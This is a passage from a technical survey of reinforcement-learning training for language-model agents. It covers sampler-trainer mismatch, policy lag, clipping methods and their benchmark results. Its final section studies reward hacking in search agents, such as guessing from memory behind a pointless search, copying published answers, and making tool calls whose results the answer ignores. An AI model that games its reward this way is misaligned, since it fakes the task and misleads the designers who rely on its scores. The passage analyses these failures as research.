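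So a run can be stable while most of its mismatch remains, which is hard to explain if stability depends on the average size of the rounding error. Ke and colleagues suggest that errors in some places affect the updates more than errors in others. Drift would also fit this result, because it depends on errors that keep pointing in the same direction, but they didn't measure drift. They tested only models from one family, trained on mathematics.

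FP16 also did little to improve the mixture-of-experts models that Yu, Zhao and colleagues trained. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks over three seeds.

| Model | No correction | FP16 | Truncated importance sampling | Their variable cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | 31.0 | 31.0 | 31.4 | 34.8 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 35.8 | 36.1 | 36.0 | 37.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 68.3 | 68.5 | 69.1 | 69.9 |

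With more precise numbers, the two programs are less likely to pick different experts, but they still can. The uncorrected runs in this test still beat the untrained models, so there was no collapse for FP16 to prevent. The results therefore don't contradict Qi and colleagues' gains in less stable runs, but they do show that other corrections can still help when FP16 is used.

*Beyond Precision* (2026) raises a different objection, that the mismatch grows as training goes wrong and isn't a fixed property of the software. Its remedy is to lower the learning rate when responses suddenly get longer. Qi and colleagues had also seen the mismatch grow before each collapse, so the mismatch and the failing training probably make each other worse. But response length hardly changed in the search-agent collapses that Deng, Li and colleagues traced, so it would have given no warning there.

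The later work still supports FP16 as an easy and often effective remedy. But it weakens the claim that precision is the root cause, because matching the rounding in the right places also works.

### When the sampler falls behind

The sampler and trainer can differ because of outdated weights as well as rounding. Agent tasks can take anywhere from minutes to hours, so a trainer that waits for every rollout leaves hardware idle. In *asynchronous* training, the sampler keeps generating while the trainer updates the model, so many rollouts come from older weights. The resulting difference in probabilities is called *policy lag*, and it remains even when the sampling and training software match perfectly.

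Li, Zhou and Lan separate the two sources exactly. If $p_\theta$ is the trainer's current probability for a token, $p_{\text{old}}$ is the trainer's probability using the sampler's older weights, and $q$ is the sampler's probability, then

$$\log p_\theta-\log q=\underbrace{(\log p_\theta-\log p_{\text{old}})}_{\text{policy lag}}+\underbrace{(\log p_{\text{old}}-\log q)}_{\text{numerical discrepancy}}.$$

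Suppose the sampler gave a token a probability of 0.10, the trainer gives it 0.08 with the same weights, and later updates have lowered the trainer's probability to 0.04. The total difference in natural log probability is −0.92, of which −0.69 comes from the later updates (lag) and −0.22 from the numerical discrepancy between the sampler and the trainer. Measuring the two parts separately takes one extra pass through the trainer with the old weights.

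In 40-step runs on Countdown, a puzzle about reaching a target number, the discrepancy from an 8-bit sampler stayed near 0.02 per token, while the lag of a sampler that never received new weights grew about a hundredfold.

Lag grows because it feeds on itself. Each update moves the trainer further from the sampler, which makes the rollouts less representative and the next update more biased. If $\Delta_k$ is the total change in the trainer's weights after $k$ steps, $\eta$ is the learning rate, $g_k$ is the correct gradient and $b_k$ is the bias, then

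$$\Delta_{k+1}=\Delta_k+\eta\,(g_k+b_k),\qquad b_k\approx-M\Delta_k.$$

The matrix $M$ describes how the bias depends on the distance already travelled. In a direction where $M$ has a negative eigenvalue $\lambda$, each step multiplies the error by $1-\eta\lambda$, a factor greater than 1. If the factor is 1.1, the error grows about sevenfold in 20 steps and 45-fold in 40. Copying the trainer's weights to the sampler resets $\Delta$ to zero.

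The evidence for this loop is fairly good. Under score centering, the measured bias grew in proportion to the distance travelled and reached 2.5 times the gradient's noise by step 40, while under importance sampling it stayed within the noise. *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* (2026) reports a related pattern in Llama models. Whether a run collapsed depended on the learning rate multiplied by the number of updates between weight copies. The runs that collapsed at learning rates of 10⁻⁶, 5 × 10⁻⁷, 2 × 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁷ did so after 32, 64, 160 and 320 updates respectively, so the product was the same each time. These counts are approximate because the paper records collapses only when the sampler gets new weights.

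### When importance sampling stops working

Importance sampling can correct for lag, but only while the weights stay fairly even. The *effective sample size* measures this. As a fraction of the batch, it is

$$\frac{1}{\mathbb E_q[\rho^2]},\qquad \rho=\frac{p_\theta}{p_{\text{old}}}.$$

If every token has a ratio of 1, the fraction is 1. If nine out of ten tokens have a ratio of 0.5 and the tenth has 5.5, the average ratio is still 1, but the fraction is 0.31, so the ten tokens carry about as much information as three.

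Li, Zhou and Lan put the limit at one half. On a 1.7B model with a stale sampler, the fraction fell below one half at step 11. Importance sampling stopped tracking ordinary on-policy training at around the same time, and by step 30 it had deviated 152 times as far as two on-policy runs typically differ. They saved models only every five steps, so the match in timing is approximate. One half is a sensible alarm threshold, but this evidence doesn't show that it is right for other models.

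The next table compares corrections on a 0.6B model after 40 steps. The first number is the deviation from on-policy training, where 1 is the typical difference between two on-policy runs. The second is test accuracy, which started at 8.2% and reached 46.5% with on-policy training.

| Correction | 8-bit sampler | Stale sampler | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.7, 26.4% | 345, 0.2% | 107, 0.2% |
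| PPO's clip | 14.3, 26.2% | 699, 0.0% | not tested |
| Truncated importance sampling | 0.7, 43.2% | 4.5, 20.9% | 3.9, 27.1% |
| Score centering | 0.8, 46.5% | 31.7, 12.2% | 28.1, 18.4% |
| Importance sampling with centering | 1.1, 46.0% | 2.1, 32.0% | 2.6, 30.5% |
| Discrepancy-lag correction | not applicable | 1.9, 31.7% | 2.2, 30.3% |

Score centering works well when the mismatch comes from rounding but badly when it comes from lag. It removes the drift, but the remaining signal is still averaged over the old sampler's text. Marek and Ryabinin had already found this weakness, and they recommend combining the two methods when the sampler is stale. *Regularized Score Centering* (2026) also finds that score centering can get worse as the sampler becomes more stale, on Countdown and on mathematics with a mixture-of-experts model.

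PPO's clip performed badly here, but it still worked with stale data in Marek and Ryabinin's tests. Li, Zhou and Lan attribute the difference to which model the clip uses for comparison. Their version compared the current model with the trainer's model from just before each batch, so it couldn't detect the lag that had built up over earlier batches.

### Correcting each part separately

The *discrepancy-lag correction* uses a different remedy for each part. Its update is

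$$\hat g=\sum_t A_t\,(m_t\rho_t s_t-C_t),$$

where $A_t$ is the advantage and $s_t$ is the gradient of the token's log-probability. The ratio $\rho_t$ corrects for lag. The factor $m_t$ is 0 for tokens whose ratio has moved too far and 1 for the rest. Unlike the ordinary clip, it also drops tokens with negative advantages whose ratio exceeds 3. The term $C_t$ is the sampler's average of $m_t\rho_t s_t$, and subtracting it removes the drift that comes from rounding. When the effective sample size falls below one half, the software *resynchronises*, copying the trainer's weights to the sampler.

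On the 0.6B model, the new method did no better than importance sampling with centering. On the 1.7B model with a stale sampler, the new method reached 51.9%, compared with 57.6% for on-policy training, 36.6% for importance sampling with the same resynchronising rule and 0.5% for importance sampling alone. Importance sampling with centering wasn't tested at that size. On an 8B model, with one run per method, importance sampling with centering did slightly better than the new method, at 51.8% against 49.6%.

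Resynchronising the sampler with the trainer kept the 1.7B runs from collapsing. Without it, two of three runs ended less accurate than the untrained model, although the probabilities they assigned to the sampler's text still looked normal. The trained model had shifted toward text that the old sampler almost never produced, so neither the corrections nor the usual measurements could detect the change. Developers who train asynchronously therefore need to check new output from the trained model as well as statistics on old rollouts.

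### What the remedies cost

Two other remedies change the software. *Batch-invariant kernels* add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and VeXact combines them with shared model code to get an exact match. *Router replay*, as *FP8-RL* (2026) describes it, records the experts the sampler chose for each token and makes the trainer use them.

| Remedy | What it corrects | What it leaves | Main cost |
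|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 | most rounding differences | some routing differences, lag | possible overflow in very large models |
| Batch-invariant kernels and shared code | all numerical discrepancy | lag | slower sampling, much engineering |
| Router replay | different choices of experts | other rounding, lag | recording every choice |
| Truncated importance sampling | most bias at each token | bias on capped tokens and earlier text | a threshold to choose |
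| Score centering | drift | bias from lag | recording 128 probabilities per token |
| Resynchronising | lag | numerical discrepancy | copying weights, fresher rollouts |

In practice, the added time depends heavily on the software. Marek and Ryabinin report that score centering added less than 1% to training time with their own sampler. In Li, Zhou and Lan's vLLM setup, recording the extra probabilities doubled generation time and raised the whole step from 50 to 62 seconds. Their discrepancy-lag correction took 113 seconds per step, though they say about 19 of those were avoidable.

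On-policy training took 50 seconds per step in the same setup and gave better results, and copying the weights took only about a second. For short puzzles like these, avoiding lag is therefore better than correcting for it. Asynchronous training makes sense when slow rollouts would otherwise leave the hardware idle. In a more realistic test, the sampler received new weights after every step and its rollouts were about three versions old on average. Uncorrected training ended at 0%, importance sampling at 52.9% and the discrepancy-lag correction at 55.9%, compared with 56.8% for on-policy training. The discrepancy-lag correction took 80 seconds per step, nearly twice the 44 seconds for importance sampling, and its three-point advantage is based on one run of each method.

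Nearly all of this evidence comes from mathematics problems and number puzzles. The mismatch may affect search agents more, since their rollouts are long, vary in duration and contain less predictable text. Using a sampler like VeXact to repeat a search-agent training run that collapsed would show how much of the collapse came from the mismatch and how much from penalties for wrong answers.

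## Limiting how far each update moves the model

Clipping limits how much a model can change when training uses one batch of rollouts for several updates. A tight limit helps keep training stable, but it can stop the model from learning to use words and actions it rarely tries. Researchers have proposed several ways to set the limit, and their experiments have conflicting results about which are stable.

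### What the clip does to one token

Suppose the agent's second query for the fragrance question includes the word "hometown", which had a probability of 0.10 when the model wrote it. The word's importance ratio times the advantage determines how strongly it contributes to the next update. With a clip range of 0.2, the word stops contributing once its probability rises above 0.12 in a successful rollout or falls below 0.08 in a failed one. Clipping doesn't bring the probability back within these limits, and updates to other words can keep changing it.

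Penalties on a word that has become more likely still have no limit. If the probability of "hometown" has risen from 0.10 to 0.40, its ratio is 4, so an advantage of −1 gives a push of −4. *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) argues that such uneven weights can have unpredictable effects as they build up during training.

A word in a successful rollout can also lose probability. If "hometown" has fallen from 0.1 to 0.03, its ratio is 0.3, so the push to raise it again is only 0.3 times as strong as at the first update. *When Importance Sampling Misallocates Credit* (2025) argues that this weighting is backwards because it gives the least reinforcement to the words that need it most.

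### Keeping rare words alive

The upper limit restricts rare tokens much more than common ones. With a range of 0.2, a token with a probability of 0.01 stops being reinforced once it reaches 0.012, while a token at 0.9 can never reach its limit of 1.08. In *DAPO*'s experiments, the tokens that hit the upper limit had an average probability below 0.2. *What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (2026) adds that the ratios of rare tokens vary more, so a single range clips them at a different rate from common ones. It proposes a separate range for each band of probability.

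*DAPO* raises the upper limit from 0.2 to 0.28, which lets the rare word's probability reach 0.0128. The difference is small for one batch, but if every batch rewarded the word and raised its probability exactly to the limit, it would get from 1% to 10% in 10 batches instead of 13. The change kept entropy from collapsing and raised the AIME 2024 score from 36% to 38%. Yu and colleagues left the lower limit unchanged because loosening it would let training push the probability of rare words to zero. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also reports that the two limits have opposite effects on entropy.

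*MiniMax-M1* (2025), a paper on the Chinese company MiniMax's reasoning model, reports that the higher limit was not enough. Words such as "However" and "Wait", which often begin a new line of reasoning, were rare in the base model. The first update on a batch often raised their probability so much that the clip excluded them from later updates on that batch. The company blamed its 16 updates per batch, but DAPO's runs also used 16, so the number of updates can't be the whole explanation. MiniMax's unusual model architecture may have made the problem worse.

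MiniMax's alternative, CISPO, limits the weight on a token but never removes the token. Its update is

$$\hat g=\sum_t \min(\rho_t,c)\,A_t\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t),$$

where $\rho_t$ is the importance ratio and $c$ is the cap. With a cap of 1.2, "hometown" at a probability of 0.40 still gets a push of +1.2 in a successful rollout. In a failed one it gets −1.2 instead of −4, so here CISPO is stricter than the ordinary clip. On mathematics with a 32B model, CISPO matched DAPO's score in half as many steps.

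### A gradual limit

Two unrelated methods share the abbreviation SAPO: Soft Adaptive Policy Optimization and Search Agent Policy Optimization. The soft method comes from Alibaba's Qwen team. Gao, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Adaptive Policy Optimization*, replace the cutoff with a factor that shrinks gradually as the ratio moves away from 1:

$$w=\frac{1}{\cosh^2\!\big(\tfrac{\tau}{2}(\rho-1)\big)}.$$

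The temperature $\tau$ is 1 for positive advantages and 1.05 for negative ones. A word with a ratio of 4 keeps about a sixth of its ordinary push. In a failed rollout, a word with a ratio of 0.3 keeps 88% of its push, whereas the ordinary clip would remove all of it.

The higher temperature for negative advantages weakens penalties slightly faster. Gao and colleagues argue that penalties are riskier because lowering one word's score raises the scores of all other words in the vocabulary, most of which make no sense in that context. In their experiments, training was most stable with a negative temperature of 1.05 and least stable with 0.95. This is surprising because the two settings change the penalty by only about 1% at a ratio of 1.5, and most ratios were much closer to 1. They don't report repeated runs, so chance may explain part of the difference.

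### One ratio for the whole response

GSPO, the method from Zheng and colleagues, gives every token in a response the same ratio, which is the geometric mean of the token ratios:

$$s=\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/|y|}.$$

Here $x$ is the prompt and $y$ is a response of $|y|$ tokens. If $s$ passes the limit, GSPO discards the whole response. The team argues that the correction should apply to the whole response because the reward does. They also argue that importance sampling works by averaging over many samples, but each token's ratio comes from just one.

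Averages over many tokens change little, so the limits have to be very narrow. Zheng and colleagues set them at 0.9997 and 1.0004. If "hometown" has a ratio of 4 in a successful response of 1,000 tokens and nothing else has changed, $s$ is about 1.0014, and GSPO discards all 1,000 tokens. But if another word has a ratio of 0.25, the two cancel, $s$ is exactly 1, and GSPO keeps every token, including the two whose probabilities changed by a factor of four. *Trajectory-Aware Policy Optimization* (2026) criticizes both effects.

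GSPO discarded about a hundred times as many tokens as GRPO but still learned faster. It also worked well for mixture-of-experts models. In one such model, a single update changed about 10% of the experts chosen for the same text, which made the ratios for individual tokens fluctuate. GSPO trained this model properly without the router replay that GRPO needed.

In practice, GSPO's clipping discards responses whose probability has changed too much. This probably explains why GSPO works better than the theory about importance sampling does. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) removed the importance weights but kept the clipping, and the learning curves mostly overlapped. Removing the weights should make little difference, since nearly every response that survives clipping has a weight within a fraction of a percent of 1.

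The table shows the push on "hometown" under each method, for advantages of +1 and −1.

| Rollout and ratio | Standard clip | DAPO | CISPO, cap 1.2 | Soft Adaptive Policy Optimization | GSPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful, 0.3 | +0.3 | +0.3 | +0.3 | +0.27 | about +1 or 0 |
| Successful, 1.25 | 0 | +1.25 | +1.2 | +1.23 | about +1 or 0 |
| Successful, 4 | 0 | 0 | +1.2 | +0.72 | about +1 or 0 |
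| Failed, 0.3 | 0 | 0 | −0.3 | −0.26 | about −1 or 0 |
| Failed, 1.25 | −1.25 | −1.25 | −1.2 | −1.23 | about −1 or 0 |
| Failed, 4 | −4 | −4 | −1.2 | −0.63 | about −1 or 0 |

### Testing the methods on agents

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ARLArena*, compared these methods on household tasks (ALFWorld), online shopping (WebShop), the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, and mathematics with Python. They first built a standard test bed, because an unstable setup could hide differences between the methods. Except in mathematics, they began by fine-tuning a 4B model on its own high-scoring rollouts. They then added a penalty for badly formatted output and, where needed, a KL penalty. Finally, they tuned each method's settings until its success rate levelled off. With GRPO on ALFWorld, fine-tuning raised the success rate by 21 points, the format penalty by 7, and the KL penalty by 18.

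The team then varied four parts of the algorithm one at a time: how to average the loss over tokens, how to clip, which groups of rollouts to keep, and how to calculate advantages. The table shows the results for clipping. The first three columns give the percentage of tasks completed, and the two AIME columns give the percentage of problems solved in at least one of four attempts.

| Method | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | AIME | AIME 2025 |
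|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 62.4 | 57.7 | 83.9 | 50.0 | 30.8 |
| GSPO | 78.6 | 72.5 | 82.2 | 51.3 | 38.0 |
| CISPO | 54.4 | 54.7 | 26.0 | 36.5 | 30.9 |
| Soft Adaptive Policy Optimization | 25.2 | 52.1 | 30.3 | 45.0 | 30.9 |

Wang and colleagues call CISPO and the soft clip "tolerant" because they keep tokens that GRPO would remove. On ALFWorld, both learned faster than GRPO and GSPO at first but collapsed around step 130, with exploding gradients and a sharp drop in the share of correctly formatted actions. GSPO improved steadily.

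The team traced the collapse to failed rollouts whose tokens had already become less likely. The standard clip removes the penalty on these tokens, while the tolerant methods keep it (fourth row of the table of pushes). As training broke down, these tokens made up a rapidly growing share of all tokens outside the usual limits.

To test this explanation, the team discarded text from failed attempts if its average probability had fallen too far. The success rate on ALFWorld rose from 54.4% to 78.9% for CISPO and from 25.2% to 76.9% for the soft clip, about the same as GSPO. Other remedies did worse. A stronger KL penalty and larger batches for each update both helped the soft clip but hurt CISPO. Removing the repeated penalties on increasingly unlikely text was enough to prevent these collapses, which is good evidence that those penalties caused them.

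The team's combined method, SAMPO (Stable Agentic Multi-turn Policy Optimization), uses GSPO's clip, GiGPO's comparison of actions from the same state, and dynamic sampling. SAMPO averaged 60.2 and GRPO 48.1, a gain of 25.2%. These averages cover only the three tasks other than mathematics, and they mix success rates with task scores on different scales. The paper also includes a second set of WebShop results for SAMPO, which would reduce the gain to 23.9%.

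SAMPO's success rates averaged 86.4%, GSPO's 77.8% and GRPO's 68.0%, so switching to GSPO's clip gives about half of SAMPO's gain over GRPO. Adding dynamic sampling to GRPO alone hurt performance. Early in training, it removed groups in which every rollout failed, even though differences in the rollouts' format penalties were teaching the model to write valid actions.

### Averaging by token or by rollout

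GRPO's original formula gives every rollout the same total weight, while averaging over all tokens gives longer rollouts more weight. *DAPO* averages by token because long failures often contain gibberish and repetition, which the original formula penalizes too weakly. This change raised the AIME 2024 score only from 41% to 42%, but the team found that it also made training more stable. However, it can let penalties outweigh rewards, as happened in the search agents that Wu, Xie and colleagues studied.

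The best averaging method seems to depend on the task. In *ARLArena*, averaging by sequence instead of by token raised GRPO's success rate on ALFWorld from 62.4% to 72.6%, but lowered its AIME score from 50.0% to 27.6%. The team notes that response lengths vary much more in mathematics. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), which trained an 8B model on mathematics, got the best results by giving each question equal weight. When the rest of its recipe was well tuned, averaging by rollout reached about the same final score.

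### When good searches become less likely

Search Agent Policy Optimization addresses successful rollouts that lose probability. In *Improving Search Agent with One Line of Code*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained search agents with Search-R1's method and tracked the importance ratios. The ratios stayed near 1 at first, then dropped sharply. Clipping began to remove many more tokens, and the reward fell.

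The team argues that low ratios make training fail because they shrink the updates that would restore good actions. To counter this, it adds a term to the objective for each token:

$$\gamma\,\mathbb 1[\rho<\tau,\;A>0]\,\log\rho.$$

The term applies only in successful rollouts, to tokens whose ratio is below the threshold $\tau$. The team sets $\tau$ to 1, so any loss of probability counts. With $\gamma$ at 0.1, the term adds a push of 0.1 however far the token's probability has fallen. At a ratio of 0.3, this raises the ordinary push from 0.3 to 0.4, but at a ratio of 0.01 it makes the push eleven times as strong. The LLDS penalty from Deng, Li and colleagues is similar, but it applies only when a turn as a whole has become less likely.

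Li and colleagues report an average exact match of 0.442 with a 3B model, 10.6 points above Search-R1's published score of 0.336. When they trained GRPO themselves with the same reward and number of steps, it scored 0.388 and the new method 0.429, a gain of 4.1 points. About half of the 10.6-point gain therefore came from other differences in training. With the penalty applied to every token, the score was only 0.398, so the choice of tokens matters. On a Llama model of the same size, the method raised the score from 0.322 to 0.422.

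These results suggest that the penalty is useful, but the explanation for the collapse is incomplete. If shrinking updates were the only problem, the model would stop learning but keep its existing skills. The ratios also return to 1 when training starts on a new batch. Something else must be making good actions less likely, plausibly the penalties on similar failed rollouts.

### Stability and exploration

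On long mathematics problems, several results are the opposite of those in *ARLArena*. Gao and colleagues found that GSPO collapsed early, while training with their soft clip stayed stable. They used the GSPO settings of Zheng and colleagues, who had reported stable training on a model from the same base. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* also reports that GSPO runs suddenly broke down several times. Restarting from an earlier checkpoint rescued the 8B model but not a much larger one. CISPO was more reliable, and caps of 4, 5 and 8 gave similar results. But with DAPO's clip, increasing the upper limit raised the final score up to a point and then lowered it.

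The results may disagree because "sequence" means different things. Wang and colleagues split each rollout into turns, of at most 512 tokens outside mathematics, and applied GSPO to each turn separately. In long reasoning, a single ratio covers thousands of tokens. At the upper limit of 1.0004, a response of 10,000 tokens could become about 55 times as likely before GSPO discarded it. The cap on CISPO's weights is an unlikely explanation, because training in *ARLArena* collapsed even with a cap of 1.2, much tighter than in the mathematics runs.

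Results also depend on the size of the model and the task. When Wang and colleagues repeated their tests with an 8B model, both tolerant methods still did badly on ALFWorld. On WebShop they matched GRPO at about 74%, but GSPO reached 83%.

None of these comparisons of clipping methods included a search agent, so the ranking from household tasks and puzzles may not hold for search. Many search agents train on the whole rollout as one sequence. GSPO would then average a damaged final turn with the good searches before it, and might keep or discard them together. Applying GSPO to each turn separately would be closer to what worked in *ARLArena*.

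The diagnosis is more likely to carry over to other settings than the ranking. Using a different method, Deng, Li and colleagues also found that penalties on improbable text did the most damage in search agents. If this is right, stability and exploration conflict less than they seem to, because exploration depends on rewarding rare tokens in successful rollouts and stability depends on limiting penalties for improbable tokens in failed ones. CISPO with the harmful penalties removed does both, and it performed as well as GSPO on ALFWorld.

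Developers can also rely less on the clip by making fewer updates per batch. When Wang and colleagues collected more rollouts before each round of updates, which made more of the data out of date, success on ALFWorld fell from 60.8% to 52.7%, and single-attempt accuracy on AIME fell from 27.0% to 19.5%. With one update per batch and no mismatch between the sampler and the trainer, all of these clipping methods change the model in the same way.

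## Reward hacking in search agents

An agent can learn the wrong behaviour even when training is stable. *Reward hacking* means earning a high reward in a way the task's designer did not intend. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) similarly defines it as exploiting weaknesses in the evaluation instead of accomplishing the task. The model doesn't need to plan this, because training strengthens any behaviour that earns a reward.

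Reward hacking is often hard to define in search agents. The usual reward depends only on the final answer, and designers rarely say whether they also care how the agent found it.

### Two formal definitions

Formal definitions separate the *proxy reward*, which training uses, from the *true reward*, which measures what the designer wants. Let $J(\pi)$ be the average reward that a policy $\pi$ earns. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy *hackable* if there are two policies for which

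$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi)<J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi)>J_{\text{true}}(\pi').$$

Switching from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ then raises the proxy reward and lowers the true one. They prove that if an agent can adopt any policy, such a switch exists unless the proxy ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does or one of the two rewards is constant. Hacking is therefore possible with nearly every practical reward, though training will not necessarily lead to it.

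*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking by the outcome of training instead. The proxy reward must correlate with the true reward on the behaviour of a base policy, such as the model before reinforcement learning. Hacking has occurred if the policy trained on the proxy earns a lower true reward than the base policy. In one traffic simulation, a reward for average speed led automated cars to block the on-ramps to a highway, so traffic on the highway moved faster while the cars on the ramps stood still.

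The table shows what exact match gives for five things a search agent might do, and what two possible true rewards would give.

| Behaviour | Exact match | If the designer wants right answers | If the designer wants researched answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds the evidence and answers correctly | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Makes a pointless search, then guesses correctly from memory | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Finds the published answer to the test question and copies it | 1 | 1 | 0 |
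| Answers wrongly | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gives no answer | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose one agent researches every question and gets 60% right, while another guesses from memory and gets 65% right. If the designer only wants right answers, the guesser is better and nothing has gone wrong. If the designer wants researched answers, the guesser still scores higher on exact match, 65 to 60, but the researcher scores higher on the true reward, 60 to 0, so exact match is hackable. Under the definition from Laidlaw and colleagues, whether an agent is reward hacking also depends on where it started. If training raised the share of correct, researched answers from 20% to 40%, it would not count as hacking, even if the agent also guessed a lot.

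Copying a published answer gets the same scores in the table, but in this case the agent did find real evidence. Copying would satisfy someone who just wanted the answer, but it is a clear hack to a designer who wrote the question to train or test searching. Giving no answer can't be a way of earning a high reward, because it earns nothing.

### How far memory can take an agent

Guessing from memory is a problem only if the model can guess well. *Think Big, Search Small* (2026) tested two models on 3,869 questions without a search engine. DeepSeek's model scored 36.65% by exact match, and Qwen3-32B scored 18.58%. On questions like these, an outcome reward often can't distinguish research from recall, and it is even less able to when the search collection lacks the documents needed to answer the question.

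Search agents can rarely answer harder questions from memory. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026) compared six agents on 830 questions. On 366 of them, some agents retrieved the key evidence and others did not. The agents that retrieved it answered correctly 73.8% of the time, and the others 2.2%.

The successful agents may still have guessed first and then searched for confirmation. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) found that agents mostly searched from their own hypotheses instead of following leads in the retrieved text, and often failed to use evidence that supported the right answer. When the researchers blocked that evidence, searching could produce worse results than answering from memory. So searches do matter on hard questions, even though the agent's prior guesses strongly influence them.

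### When the agent stops answering

Xu, Lu and colleagues use the term *answer avoidance* for the failure described earlier, in which an agent trained with an F1 reward began leaving questions unanswered. They attribute this to the reward, which is zero for both missing and wrong answers. The accuracy of the answers the agent did give hardly changed, which suggests that it was skipping easy and hard questions alike.

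This is better described as a form of training collapse, which the reward did nothing to prevent. It isn't reward hacking in the ordinary sense, because the agent's reward fell.

However, a behaviour can become more common without earning more reward. Suppose that on a hard question the model answers correctly 5% of the time, answers wrongly 90% of the time, and gives no answer the other 5%. Wrong answers and missing answers both earn zero, but wrong answers are 18 times as common, so the average update lowers their raw score 18 times as much. The probability they lose is split between right answers and giving no answer. This could start the drift, but it doesn't explain why the habit would spread to questions the agent could answer.

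Giving wrong and missing answers the same reward allows answer avoidance, but it can't be the whole explanation either. Exact match also scores them equally, yet training with it was more stable. F1 should encourage answering more than exact match does, since it gives credit for partly right answers.

As a remedy, the team applied penalties of 0.1 each for a missing answer and for a rollout without a search. The table shows how these penalties affected average scores over seven test sets.

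| Training reward | 7B, exact match | 7B, F1 | 3B, exact match | 3B, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.391 | 0.471 | 0.288 | 0.350 |
| Exact match | 0.422 | 0.496 | 0.297 | 0.352 |
| F1 with penalties | 0.429 | 0.525 | 0.321 | 0.400 |

The penalties gave the best scores for both models. Xu, Lu and colleagues applied them together, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

Both penalties could also create new problems. With the penalty for a missing answer, a wrong answer scores higher than no answer, which rewards the worse behaviour if users would rather hear "I don't know" than something false. Exact match and F1 would not reveal this problem, because both give zero for a wrong answer and for a missing one. An agent that already knows the answer can avoid the penalty for not searching by running any search at all.

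### Reasoning markers that multiply

The team's other PPO collapse, in which reasoning markers multiplied, happened with an exact-match reward and a "slow" prompt. This prompt tells the model to reason between these markers, called think tags, whenever it gets new information. A "fast" prompt lets it search or answer directly.

In one example from before the collapse, the model was asked when the Jacksonville Jaguars last made the playoffs. It wrote four blocks of reasoning, one containing only "2007", before its first search, and then correctly answered 2017. In an example from after the collapse, it was asked when the first Curious George book came out. The search engine returned an article that gave 1941, and the model wrote "1941" in block after block without ever answering. The dataset's reference answer was 1939, so the date in the article would have scored zero anyway.

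Shortly before the collapse, rollouts with more think tags tended to earn more reward, with a correlation of 0.43, compared with −0.05 in a stable run. Xu, Lu and colleagues suggest that the model was adding tags as a shortcut to higher reward. But the checker ignores the tags, so adding them can't raise the reward by itself. Poor credit assignment is a more likely explanation. The tags appeared in successful rollouts, and training reinforced them along with everything else. The correlation also pools different questions, so it could arise because the model used more tags on questions it found easy.

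The fast prompt kept training stable and raised average exact match from 0.403 to 0.422 for the 7B model and from 0.289 to 0.297 for the 3B model. The 7B model's score rose 6.6 points on HotpotQA but fell 2.6 points on another multi-hop set. These results are a good reason not to require reasoning before every action in this setup, but they don't show that reasoning harms search agents in general.

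### Three algorithms and their search habits

Xu, Lu and colleagues compared REINFORCE, PPO and GRPO using the fast prompt. The table gives the 7B model's scores, each followed by the average number of searches per question.

| Algorithm | Training | Single-hop questions | Multi-hop questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | stable | 0.520, 1.02 searches | 0.354, 1.68 searches |
| PPO | stable | 0.520, 1.96 searches | 0.348, 1.98 searches |
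| GRPO | often collapsed | 0.512, 1.03 searches | 0.355, 1.84 searches |

The paper's overall averages, which put REINFORCE 1.5 points ahead of PPO, exaggerate the differences because they are calculated in different ways. PPO's is an average over the seven test sets, while those for REINFORCE and GRPO are averages of the single-hop and multi-hop scores. Averaged over the seven sets, REINFORCE gets 0.425, and PPO and GRPO both get 0.422. REINFORCE has a clearer lead on the 3B model, with 0.328 compared with about 0.32 for GRPO and 0.297 for PPO.

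The number of searches differs much more. PPO's agent made about two searches whether the question needed one fact or several. The team thinks this is because PPO's value model fails to penalize redundant searches. But the reward doesn't penalize searches either, so none of the algorithms directly trained the agent to avoid them. The extra searches are wasteful, but they are not reward hacking. *SearchArt* (2026) also reports persistent over-searching when training a search agent with reinforcement learning.

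The paper's main text describes REINFORCE as having no baseline, but the appendix says that the software sampled five rollouts per question to estimate one. If so, REINFORCE also penalized wrong answers, so its stability can't be evidence that such penalties caused GRPO's collapse.

The team's final recipe combines the fast prompt, REINFORCE and the F1 reward with penalties. It scored 0.442 with the 7B model, compared with 0.403 for the team's own run of Search-R1. The team could not fully reproduce Search-R1's published result of 0.431, which the final recipe beats by only about one point.

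### Searching for form's sake

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Proof-of-Use*, define *tool-call hacking* as earning high rewards for well-formed tool calls and right answers while the agent's reasoning and actions do not causally depend on what the tools return. Search tools are especially vulnerable because an agent can ignore its search results and still be right, whereas the result of running a program usually feeds straight into the answer.

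The team describes two signs of tool-call hacking. The first is that an agent relies on a single tool whatever the question. When they retrained DeepResearcher with a larger set of tools, web search made up 94.6% of its calls. Only 3.2% of calls opened a web page, although the tools were designed for searching and then reading.

Over-reliance on one tool is weak evidence of reward hacking. The short extracts in search results may often contain the answer, in which case the agent doesn't need to open the page. The agent may also have earned its first rewards with web search and rarely tried anything else, which would be a failure of exploration.

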